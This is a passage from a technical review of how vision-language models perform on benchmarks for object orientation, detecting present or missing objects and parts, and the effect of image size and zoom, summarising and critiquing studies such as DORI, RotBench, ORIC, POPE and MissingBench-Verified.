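Models did considerably better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues think the models rely on familiar cues such as faces, which a cupboard doesn't have. But part of the difference could come from the tasks, because the categories aren't spread evenly across them. Many of the people are in the view-parallelism task, one of the easiest, while chairs and sofas are common in the rotation and inter-object tasks, which are among the hardest.

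Comparing people with cars within directional facing avoids this problem. LLaVA-1.6-34B got 42.6% of the coarse questions about people right and 36.5% of those about cars. On the angular questions, it got 39.6% right for people and 21.6% for cars. Yi-VL-6B showed a similar pattern, and two weaker models were close to chance on both. The people came from everyday photographs and the cars from crowded streets, so size and clutter may account for some of the gap, but this comparison is still better evidence of a real difference between kinds of object than the overall averages are.

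Models also did better on renders than on photographs, which Tasnim and colleagues attribute to the clutter and variety of real scenes. But here too, the type of image varies with the task. The NOCS REAL photographs, on which models did badly, belong to the difficult inter-object task, while many renders belong to the viewer-scene task, where one open model reached 94.3% on the coarse questions. A fair comparison would use the same questions for renders and photographs of the same objects.

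### Training a model on DORI

Tasnim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 27,000 DORI questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. On about 7,000 questions set aside for testing, average accuracy rose by 40 points on coarse questions and 34 points on angular ones.

Such large gains from so little training suggest that the model had been missing practice, and not some basic ability to take in orientation. But the held-out questions came from the same collections and used the same prompts as the training questions, so the model could also improve by learning the format. Tests from other researchers give a better idea of how much it learned about orientation:

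| Test by other researchers | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation (3DSRBench) | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Which side of an object faces the viewer or another object (3DSRBench) | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| Are two objects parallel? (3DSRBench) | 11.4% | 38.1% |
| Do two objects face the same way? (3DSRBench) | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| General spatial reasoning (SAT) | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| Which point is closer to the camera? (BLINK) | 64.1% | 65.3% |

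The gains are small except on the question about parallel objects, where the model's score rose by almost 27 points from a very low start. A larger Qwen model trained on SAT's own questions scored 50.0% on that question, so training data other than DORI also helps.

The earlier version of the paper has a more detailed result on facing direction, from a shorter training run. Coarse accuracy on directional facing rose from 23.4% to 75.0%, while angular accuracy stayed at about 3%. Both kinds of question use the same sort of photographs. A model that can tell left from right in three-quarters of them shouldn't do far worse than guessing when the options are in degrees, so something about the answer format or the scoring probably caused the low angular score.

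### Photographs turned on their side

DORI's canonical-orientation task turns whole pictures, and *RotBench* (2025) is devoted to this kind of test. Niu, Cho and colleagues rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to identify the rotation. The test has one set of 300 photographs and another of 50, with 25 in both, so it uses 325 different photographs.

The team cropped the photographs to squares so that a tall or wide frame couldn't reveal the answer. They also removed pictures that look much the same from every side, such as a table seen from directly above. The smaller set contains photographs with subtler cues. In one, a father lies on his back, and a viewer has to notice the couch behind him to know that he isn't standing. Three people answered this set's questions, and the table compares their results with those of several models.

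| Smaller set | Upright | 90 degrees | 180 degrees | 270 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

All these models recognized upright photographs, and several usually recognized upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. A model that detected every sideways photograph but guessed which way it was turned would average 50% on these two rotations. GPT-5 averaged exactly 50%, and the others did worse. A model can also score well on upright photographs by answering "upright" most of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about 95% of the upright photographs and 3% of the upside-down ones,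 so it mostly answered "upright" to both.

Niu and colleagues then asked only whether a photograph had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 photographs turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answer had almost nothing to do with the picture. GPT-5 got 78 of 100 right in a smaller version of the test, and could often tell the two directions apart when the question implied that the picture was on its side. Some of its mistakes in the main test came from labelling sideways pictures as upright or upside-down.

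These errors may come from mistakes in reasoning about rotation rather than in seeing the picture. A photograph turned 90 degrees counter-clockwise has its top on the left, and one turned 270 degrees has it on the right. To answer, a model must see which side the sky is on, then work out which rotation would put it there. In one example, GPT-4o correctly wrote that the sky was on the right, but wrongly claimed that a 90-degree counter-clockwise turn would put it there. This written explanation doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

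The team tried to help the models with captions, outlines of the objects and maps of their distance from the camera, but none of these made a consistent difference. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a set of 40 example images with their correct rotations didn't either.

A voting method worked much better. The software makes four copies of the photograph, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and queries the model about each one. It then subtracts the extra rotation from each answer and takes the most common result. Whatever the original rotation, one copy is upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o usually recognizes those. Voting raised its accuracy on photographs turned by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. The method needs four times as many queries, and it works only because all the possible rotations are known in advance.

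Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 COCO photographs, with mixed results. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5% to about 80%, but its scores for 90 and 270 degrees alternated, one rising as the other fell. The model seems to have switched between two fixed answers for sideways pictures without learning to tell the two rotations apart. Niu and colleagues suspect that image encoders don't represent the difference well enough, but their experiment can't confirm this. Probes that read rotation directly from an encoder's numbers are a better test.

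### Where the head points and where the eyes look

A person's head can face one object while the eyes look at another, so researchers can separate two cues that usually go together. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table with two to four objects and had models choose which object he was looking at.

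In some photographs the man turned his head however he liked, in others he turned his head and eyes to the same object, and in others he kept his head still and moved only his eyes. The first kind gave these results, with the human scores taken from an earlier set of photographs that was about equally hard:

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
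| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GazeLLE is a vision model built to find what people are looking at, and Moondream2 is a VLM with a special function for this. Both do as well as humans on GazeFollow, a widely used test with pictures from the internet, but not on this test. In most internet pictures, the direction of the head is enough to tell what someone is looking at.

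In the photographs where only the man's eyes moved, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at when there were three or more objects on the table. The direction of his eyes had no statistically reliable effect on either model's answers. GPT-4o's answers depended partly on the eyes, but more on the head.

Following the head can't be the whole problem, however, because the models still did worse than people when the man's head and eyes pointed at the same object and the head alone was enough to find the answer. The models did make some use of the head's direction, but they seem to estimate it only roughly, since they made more mistakes when the objects were closer together.

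Zhang and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. Larger images didn't help GPT-5.2, which got about 39% right at 448 by 448 pixels, 34% at 896 and 39% at 1,024. People saw the photographs at 448 pixels and solved most of them. Listing the objects from left to right in the prompt raised accuracy by 2 points at most, so finding the objects wasn't the main difficulty.

The team considers training data the most likely cause, since few photographs clearly show eyes looking in a different direction from the head. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE on 70% of their photographs. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects, its accuracy on new photographs rose from 15.7% to 34.2%. Training on suitable examples can therefore reduce reliance on head direction, at least in this kind of network. But GazeLLE isn't a VLM, and the same three people appear in the training and test photographs,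 so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would help GPT-5.2 with people who weren't in the training photographs.

### Eye charts

Reading the direction of a tumbling E, a letter E printed in one of four directions, is a much simpler task. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu tested four chat services on six charts of 61 Es each in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026). The letters all point the same way on four of the charts and vary in direction on the other two. A seventh chart has ordinary letters as a control. Because the test uses printed charts rather than scenes, it does not directly measure how well the models read facing direction in photographs.

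The researchers used each service in its fast mode and in its thinking mode, which spends longer on an answer. Guessing would earn 25%.

| Service | Fast mode | Commonest wrong answer in fast mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 97.0% | Right (53% of errors) | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | Down (80%) | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | Right (73%) | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | Right (59%) | 64.4% |

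Accuracy varied widely with the direction the Es pointed, which the averages don't show. In fast mode, Claude correctly read every E on the chart where they pointed down and 99.5% on the chart where they pointed left, but none on the chart where they pointed up, which it usually read as down. Gemini answered "right" so often that it scored 11.0% for left, 1.4% for down and 0% for up. Both did very well on the chart where the Es pointed right, as a normal E does.

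Claude could nevertheless read Es that pointed up. In fast mode it got 98.7% right on the charts with mixed directions, which it could not have done while misreading every upward E unless those charts had very few of them. The errors arose when all the letters pointed the same way. In almost every trial the services gave a single answer for the whole chart, so they may have chosen a direction once and repeated it 61 times. If so, one wrong decision counts as 61 errors, and the study's 50,420 judgements provide much less evidence than the same number of independent judgements would. The margins of error, about one point either way in fast mode, would then be much too narrow.

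The instructions also affected accuracy. Wasif and colleagues wrote two prompts, one of which included a rule for working out the direction from the spine of the E. The rule raised Grok's accuracy in fast mode by 24.9 points but lowered Claude's by 8.3 and Gemini's by 7.6. Claude scored 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it when used through its programming interface instead of the chat service. Because scores can vary this much with the way the question is asked, a low score on a chart isn't good evidence of poor sight.

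### What the four tests have in common

The four tests measure different senses of "orientation":

| Test | What it measures | Newest models tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORI, directional facing and view parallelism | Facing direction relative to the camera | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| DORI, canonical orientation | In-plane rotation and mirror reversal of a picture | The same |
| RotBench | In-plane rotation of a photograph | GPT-5 |
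| Gaze photographs | Direction of the eyes, with the direction of the head as a competing cue | GPT-5.2 |
| Eye charts | In-plane rotation of a printed letter | Not stated |

Models' mistakes about orientation aren't spread evenly in these tests. When models are wrong, they often give the same default answer: facing the camera in DORI, "counter-clockwise" for GPT-4o in RotBench, the object in front of the head in the gaze photographs, and a favourite direction on the eye charts. The default is sometimes the most common case, since most photographs are upright and most people look roughly where their head points, but this doesn't explain Claude's preference for "down" on the eye charts. A test of orientation therefore needs a similar number of examples for each direction and a separate score for each.

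Only DORI directly tests whether models can tell which way ordinary objects in photographs face. The four newest models it includes were tested on a small and apparently difficult sample. Three scored 60% to 65% on the angular questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.5%. No human score exists for the same questions with the same answer options, so the size of the gap between these models and people is uncertain.

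## Tests of whether an object, or a part of it, is there

Current models can usually tell whether an object is in an ordinary photograph, which seems easier than telling which way it faces. They do much worse when the correct answer conflicts with what such a scene or object usually contains, both missing things that are there and reporting things that are not.

### Objects in unexpected places

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests models on objects that don't fit their surroundings. In one photograph, of an office with a train in it, GPT-5 correctly reported the computer mouse but denied that there was a train.

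The photographs come from COCO, which also supplied DORI's everyday scenes. For each photograph, the team took the smaller half of the labelled objects as candidates. They gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether each candidate would be there too. If GPT-5 answered no, the candidate counted as unexpected. The test has 1,000 questions about unexpected objects that are visible and 1,000 about plausible objects that are absent. Each model answered four wordings of every question.

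| Model | Visible objects missed | Absent objects reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 6.9% | 45.6% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |

(GPT-5's 13.4% follows from its overall accuracy. The paper also prints a figure that would make it 11.4%.)

Molmo-7B missed few objects because it answered "yes" to 69% of the questions, though "yes" was correct for only 50%. GLM-4v-9B answered "yes" to only 23%. GPT-5 leaned slightly toward "no", answering "yes" to 42%.

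Small size explains many of these misses, because about 45% of the visible objects in ORIC were smaller than 24 by 24 pixels. The clearest failures involve objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels, or about 3% of the area of a typical COCO photograph. GPT-5 missed 16% of these objects in ORIC, and Qwen3-VL-8B missed 15%. On POPE, an older test whose objects mostly fit their scenes, they missed 6% and 4% of objects this large. GPT-5's 16% has a margin of error of about six percentage points because only about 140 of ORIC's objects were this large.

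To test whether models miss an object because it is unexpected, Li's team took 50 questions from POPE and asked about a different object in the same photograph. For example, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. GPT-5's score fell from 100% to about 60%. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the photographs are the same. But a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat.

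In a larger comparison, GPT-5 missed 18.5% of visible objects chosen at random (POPE) and 28.1% of those chosen because they were unexpected (ORIC). The unexpected objects were probably smaller on average, which would explain part of the increase. But within each size group, GPT-5's miss rate was still 10 to 17 percentage points higher on ORIC than on POPE, so size doesn't explain all of it.

Wrong labels could also create apparent misses, since a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong if COCO lists an object that isn't there. Li's team had people relabel 200 of the questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B still missed 23.5% of the visible objects. Label errors therefore seem to explain few of its misses. ORIC has no human score, though, so people may overlook some of the objects too.

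The team also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions. Its false reports fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but its misses fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%.

### POPE and the tests that followed it

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), published in 2023, made yes/no questions a standard way to measure false reports. It asks six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six objects are visible and the rest are absent.

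In POPE's three versions, the absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. The open model InternVL2.5-26B falsely reported 4.0% of the random objects, 15.3% of the common ones and 24.1% of those that often appear alongside the objects shown. One would expect this pattern if the model bases its answers partly on what such scenes usually contain.

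Those figures come from *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which also checked POPE's labels. It found that 2.2% of the supposedly absent companions were in the picture and another 7.3% were unclear. Even if the model had reported all of these, its false-report rate for companions would still be about 15%, compared with 4.0% for random objects.

The labels for visible objects were much worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% unclear. For instance, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the unclear questions. InternVL2.5-78B's miss rate then fell from 16.9% to 6.6%, and InternVL2.5-26B's from 6.5% to 1.0%, so most of these two models' apparent misses came from wrong or unclear labels.

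Many models now score above 90% on both visible and absent objects in POPE, which leaves little room to measure progress. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a similar test with harder absent objects. ORIC also uses harder absent objects, chosen with CLIP as those that would best suit a similar photograph. GPT-5's rate of false reports rose from 3.9% with random absent objects to 15.6% with the ones chosen this way.

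Another successor, BEAF, pairs each photograph with a copy that has an object removed, and measures whether the model's answer changes. The edited scene remains plausible, as when a toaster is removed from a kitchen. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes parts that an object needs in order to work.

### Photographs with one essential part removed

MissingBench-Verified has 452 pairs of images, each made up of a photograph of an ordinary object and a copy that lacks one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser. The team started from 175 photographs on Wikimedia Commons and often made several pairs from one photograph by removing different parts. They used an AI image editor for 64% of the edits and a manual eraser tool for the rest.

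One of the altered objects is a kettle without a spout. The model receives the edited photograph and the question "Is there a spout visible in the image". It has to write a short justification, followed by 0 if the spout is "clearly visible", 1 if it is there but "hard to see", or 2 if it is "not visible". Only 2 is correct for the edited photograph. In a separate request, the model receives the original photograph with the same question, and either 0 or 1 is correct.

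If the model answers 0 both times, it gets the original right and the edited copy wrong, because it reports a spout whether or not there is one. If it answers 2 both times, it gets the edited copy right, but its answer for the original suggests that it can't find the spout even when it is there. The model shows that it can tell the difference only if it answers 0 or 1 for the original and 2 for the edited copy.

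Luo and colleagues put these questions to nine models on 3 and 4 October 2026.

| | Originals correct | Removed part noticed | Removed part called "clearly visible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 23.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 35.6% |
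| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 34.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 39.2% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.1% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The models scored high on the originals, so they usually knew what the part was and could find it at that size and angle. On the edited copies, every model chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see", so the errors weren't mainly cautious answers about unclear pictures.

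These models are recent, but several are their makers' faster or cheaper versions. The test didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better.

The human score comes from three annotators who saw all the photographs in random order, without being told which were edited. It is probably somewhat too high for a fair comparison with the models. The team re-edited an item if at least two annotators failed to notice the missing part, so the final set over-represents items that the annotators got right. The annotators also saw both versions of each photograph, whereas the models saw one at a time. Still, the best model scored 27 points lower, which seems too large a gap for these advantages to explain.

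All nine models failed on the same 73 items, and all nine noticed the missing part on another 72. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of items in each group would be less than one. Some removals are therefore much harder than others for current models in general, even though most of the annotators noticed every one.

Naming the missing part in the question was not the main cause of the errors. Luo and colleagues checked this by asking five of the models to list every part they could see, using a question that named no parts. The models' lists included the removed part for 20% to 49% of the edited photographs. The models also left out 10% to 14% of the parts that were present, so an omission doesn't always mean that a model noticed the absence. After a correction for this, the five models ranked in the same order as before, and their scores were within eight points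 of the originals.

### When a detector reports the part missing

In another experiment, the team gave the models a written report from an imaginary object detector, a program that finds things in images. The report named the part and gave the result as "NOT DETECTED", with a confidence of 0.03. The report was correct that the part was missing, because the team used it only with edited photographs.

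Some requests included the report before the question. In others, the model answered first and then received the photograph again with its answer, the report and a request to reconsider.

| Model | Noticed without report | Report before the question | Report after the first answer | First errors that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
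| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 84.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% | 70.5% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 73.7% |

The detector's report helped every model more when it came after the first answer, though timing may not be the reason, because only these requests included an instruction to reconsider. Most models still repeated most of their errors. In the kettle example, such a model would still answer that the spout was visible after rechecking the photograph and being told that the detector had found no spout.

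The experiment can't distinguish a model that looks at the photograph again from one that relies on the report. The team would also have needed to give false reports with the original photographs to tell the two apart.

Real detectors wouldn't provide such reliable reports either. Luo and colleagues tested three that accept a part name as text. The best, OWLv2, detected the part in 85.8% of the originals at its default setting, but it also falsely detected the removed part in 74.1% of the edited copies.

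### A probe inside one model

To find the source of the errors, Luo and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model whose internal numbers they could read. It detected 29.4% of the removed parts, fewer than any of the nine models above, and answered correctly for 97.1% of the originals.

They trained linear probes to tell edited photographs from originals using the model's internal numbers at the point where its answer begins. They measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited photograph scores higher for being edited than a randomly chosen original. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.94 from the language model's second layer to its last.

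The model's own answers separated the photographs less well. When it had to answer without reasoning first, the probability it gave to "not visible" had an AUROC of 0.82. The model may detect the missing part but lose this information when it produces the answer.

However, Luo and colleagues warn that the probes may detect traces of the editing instead of the missing part. Two results support this concern. The AUROC was already 0.87 after the first layer, and a separate probe that used only an area far from the removed part did about as well (0.734) as one that used the place where the part had been (0.727). Editing traces across the whole picture are a simpler explanation for the second result, although the distant area could contain some information about the part because the image encoder mixes information between patches.

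The immediate answers are better evidence, because nobody trained them to separate these photographs. On average, the model gave "not visible" a probability of 42% for edited photographs and 9% for originals. So some information about the missing part probably reached the answer, but often not enough to make "not visible" the most likely option.

On 179 pairs, the model detected 37.4% of the removed parts when it answered immediately and 27.9% when it reasoned first. The team then changed the model's internal numbers during reasoning by adding the average difference between those for edited and original photographs. This raised detection of removed parts to 65.2%, but the share of present parts that the model called "not visible" also rose, from 2.8% to 21.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering "not visible" more often. The section on measurements inside the model covers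 other probe studies.

### Animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of familiar things altered in several ways, often by adding a part. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 tested later. The first five had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly.

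| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Average of the first five models | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | Added a leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos on cars and shoes | Changed the number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| National flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards | Removed or replaced a piece | 26.3% | 84.7% |

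The animal and logo images look realistic but come from AI image generators, and the flags and boards are computer drawings, so none of these are real photographs. GPT-5's score on the boards shows that newer models can improve a lot on some of these tasks.

When the models miscounted an animal's legs, they gave the usual number 94% of the time. Difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain these errors, because the models also did badly on yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all the subjects in the study, they got only 25.1% of such questions right for altered pictures.

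The extra legs weren't hard to see. People counted them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, and Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at objects, got 74.4% of the leg counts right.

Vo and colleagues attribute the errors to what this report calls expectation from language, the tendency to answer with what is usually true of an object instead of what the image shows. Several of their experiments support this. When they removed the background, average accuracy across all subjects rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of answers that matched the usual fact fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. When they wrote the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell to 12.6%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

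But expectation doesn't explain all of the errors. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two example animals, one with an extra leg, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but still counted correctly in only 8.3% of cases. The same method worked much better for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

The team also used linear probes on a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on the image encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the full model scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The concern about editing traces applies here too, because the team made the five-legged animals by editing generated pictures. On simple drawings of four or five rectangles,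 which had no such traces, the probe scored 99.4% and the full model 65.5%. A drawing of five rectangles doesn't contradict any familiar fact, so this model seems to have trouble using the encoder's output even without a conflicting expectation.

### How far expectation explains these errors

Models overlook a fifth leg on an altered animal and report a spout that is missing from an object in a photograph. Expectations about what is usually there explain both errors, whereas a general tendency to report too much or to overlook things would explain only one. The same expectations explain why false reports increase when POPE asks about objects that usually appear alongside something in the photograph.

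The expectation may not always come from language. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. In 43.5% of their answers about that cell, the models gave the number that would fit the pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models couldn't have learned the expected number from text and must have inferred it from the rest of the picture. An image encoder could also learn from photographs that kettles have spouts, so an error that follows expectation doesn't show which component caused it.

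### Why recent models make few errors when describing scenes

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, found that recent models almost never fail to detect important objects. They compared four earlier models, the oldest from 2017, with five newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The test used 100 images from COCO and 100 film scenes with complicated social situations.

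The newer models had to guess in one sentence what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. The researchers collected 20 human descriptions of each image and had other people vote for the best one. An object counted as relevant if it appeared in the winning description.

If a newer model left out a relevant object, the researchers asked about the place where it appeared, for example whether a person next to a wall was holding anything. They counted a detection error only if the model still missed the object. In one film scene, the 2017 model missed a flashlight that Gemini detected. The older models made many detection errors on the film scenes, while the newer ones made very few on either set. The newer models also rarely mentioned objects that weren't there.

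This is good evidence that recent models notice the main things in a scene. But with only 100 images of each kind, a model that made no errors in the test could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The follow-up questions are also about objects that are in the image, which gives an advantage to a model that tends to say "yes". Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the models match people on all visual tasks.

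These results are compatible with the poor scores on MissingBench-Verified because the two studies test very different things. A good one-sentence description of a street might be "a woman cycles past a bakery". It implies a bicycle but doesn't mention the handlebar, and no one would count that omission as an error. The objects in such a description also usually fit the scene, so a model that relies partly on expectation will still be right. The questions in MissingBench-Verified are about a specific part, and the photographs are edited so that the expected answer is always wrong.

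Letting models describe things freely isn't enough to prevent the errors, since they often included removed parts when they listed everything they could see. The studies also tested different models, which could explain some of the difference. But on MissingBench-Verified, the same models answered 94% to 100% of questions correctly when the part was present and 40% to 70% when it was missing.

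## Experiments that change the size, sharpness or position of an object

Models miss small objects more often than large ones. But small objects are also more likely to be half hidden or surrounded by other things, so this difference alone doesn't establish that size causes the errors. Researchers have therefore changed the size, sharpness or position of the same object and asked the models the same question again.

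### How shrinking a photograph removes detail

LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, so the software shrinks a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to about a twelfth of its width. A street sign that was 200 pixels wide in the photograph is then about 17 pixels wide (200 × 336 / 4,000), little more than one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. If the sign has ten letters in a row, each gets less than two pixels of width, and nothing later in the system can recover the letters.

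LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens (24 × 24), so an object that fills 0.5% of the image gets about three tokens, while a dog that fills a quarter of it gets 144.

Developers accepted this loss because encoding more detail takes more computation. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many patches, and because the encoder compares every patch with every other, those comparisons take sixteen times as much computation. *Q-Zoom* (2026) describes two alternatives to a fixed size. Some models cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, and others, such as Qwen2-VL, have an encoder that produces more tokens for a larger image.

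Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out what several current services do with a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Applied to the street sign, their figures give the following:

| Model | Width of the photograph after resizing | Width of the sign | Patches or tokens across the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 336 pixels | 17 pixels | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2,212 pixels | 111 pixels | 4.0 |
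| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 2,300 pixels | about 115 pixels | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4,000 pixels | 200 pixels | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4,000 pixels | 200 pixels | 6.3 |

Google doesn't publish how many pixels one of its tokens covers, so the pixel figures for Gemini are estimates based on the smallest text it could read. The sign is now at least six times as wide as it was for LLaVA-1.5, but very large photographs are still a problem. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, and OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph.

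### Adding a close-up of the answer

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang and colleagues used 4,370 questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA collection. They marked where each answer appears and grouped the questions by how much of the image the answer filled: less than 0.5% (small), 0.5% to 5% (medium) or more than 5% (large). Each model answered once with the photograph alone and once with a close-up added. The close-up was the smallest square that contained the answer, resized to fit the model's input.

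| Model | Small answers, photograph only | Small answers, with close-up | Large answers, photograph only | Large answers, with close-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The close-up helped every model much more when the answer was small in the photograph than when it was large. This is better evidence that size matters than the difference between the small and large groups, because the questions and photographs stayed the same.

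But the close-up also shows the model where the answer is. The square fits tightly around the correct text, so a model that reads whatever is in it will often be right. With the close-up, LLaVA-1.5 scored 13 points higher on small answers than on large ones, which size alone can't explain. The hint may work best when the square contains only a word or two, or the questions about large text may be harder. Either way, LLaVA-1.5's gain of about 31 points on small answers probably overstates the effect of size.

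### Where models look when they are wrong

A model might fail on small text because it never finds the text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the image when it starts its answer. Some parts attract attention whatever the question is, so the researchers divided each part's attention by what it received when the model had to write a general description. They then added up the results inside the box around the answer and divided the total by the average for all boxes of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that the model attends to the right place no more than to the average box of that size.

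In all four open models, the average ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. The models seem to have found the text even when they misread it. One model, for example, answered "ama" instead of "moma".

Even when the ratio is above 1, most of a model's attention can fall outside the object. For example, an object that fills 1% of an image and gets 10% of the attention has a ratio of 10. *Do You See Me* (2025), a test of basic visual perception, found that models often direct only about 10% of their attention to the objects in question, and treats this as a major cause of errors. Attention is also only a rough guide to what a model uses, since a model can attend to a patch and extract little from it.

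Zhang and colleagues used the attention measurements to crop photographs automatically. The software slides windows of several sizes over the image and finds where each one contains the most attention. It picks the window that stands out most from its surroundings, enlarges that part of the photograph and gives it to the model with the original. No one has to mark where the answer is, and the model needs no further training.

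This raised LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%, about half the average gain from the hand-marked close-ups. The hand-marked close-ups may have helped more because they were cropped more accurately or because of the hint. On V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 42.4% to 62.3%, or 38 more correct answers. LLaVA-NeXT, which takes larger images, gained less on V\*, from 58.1% to 61.8%.

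LLaVA-1.5 improved only from 85.3% to 87.3% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if ordinary objects are present. The method also helped little with questions about counting or how objects relate to each other, probably because it enlarges only one region.

### Separating sharpness from size

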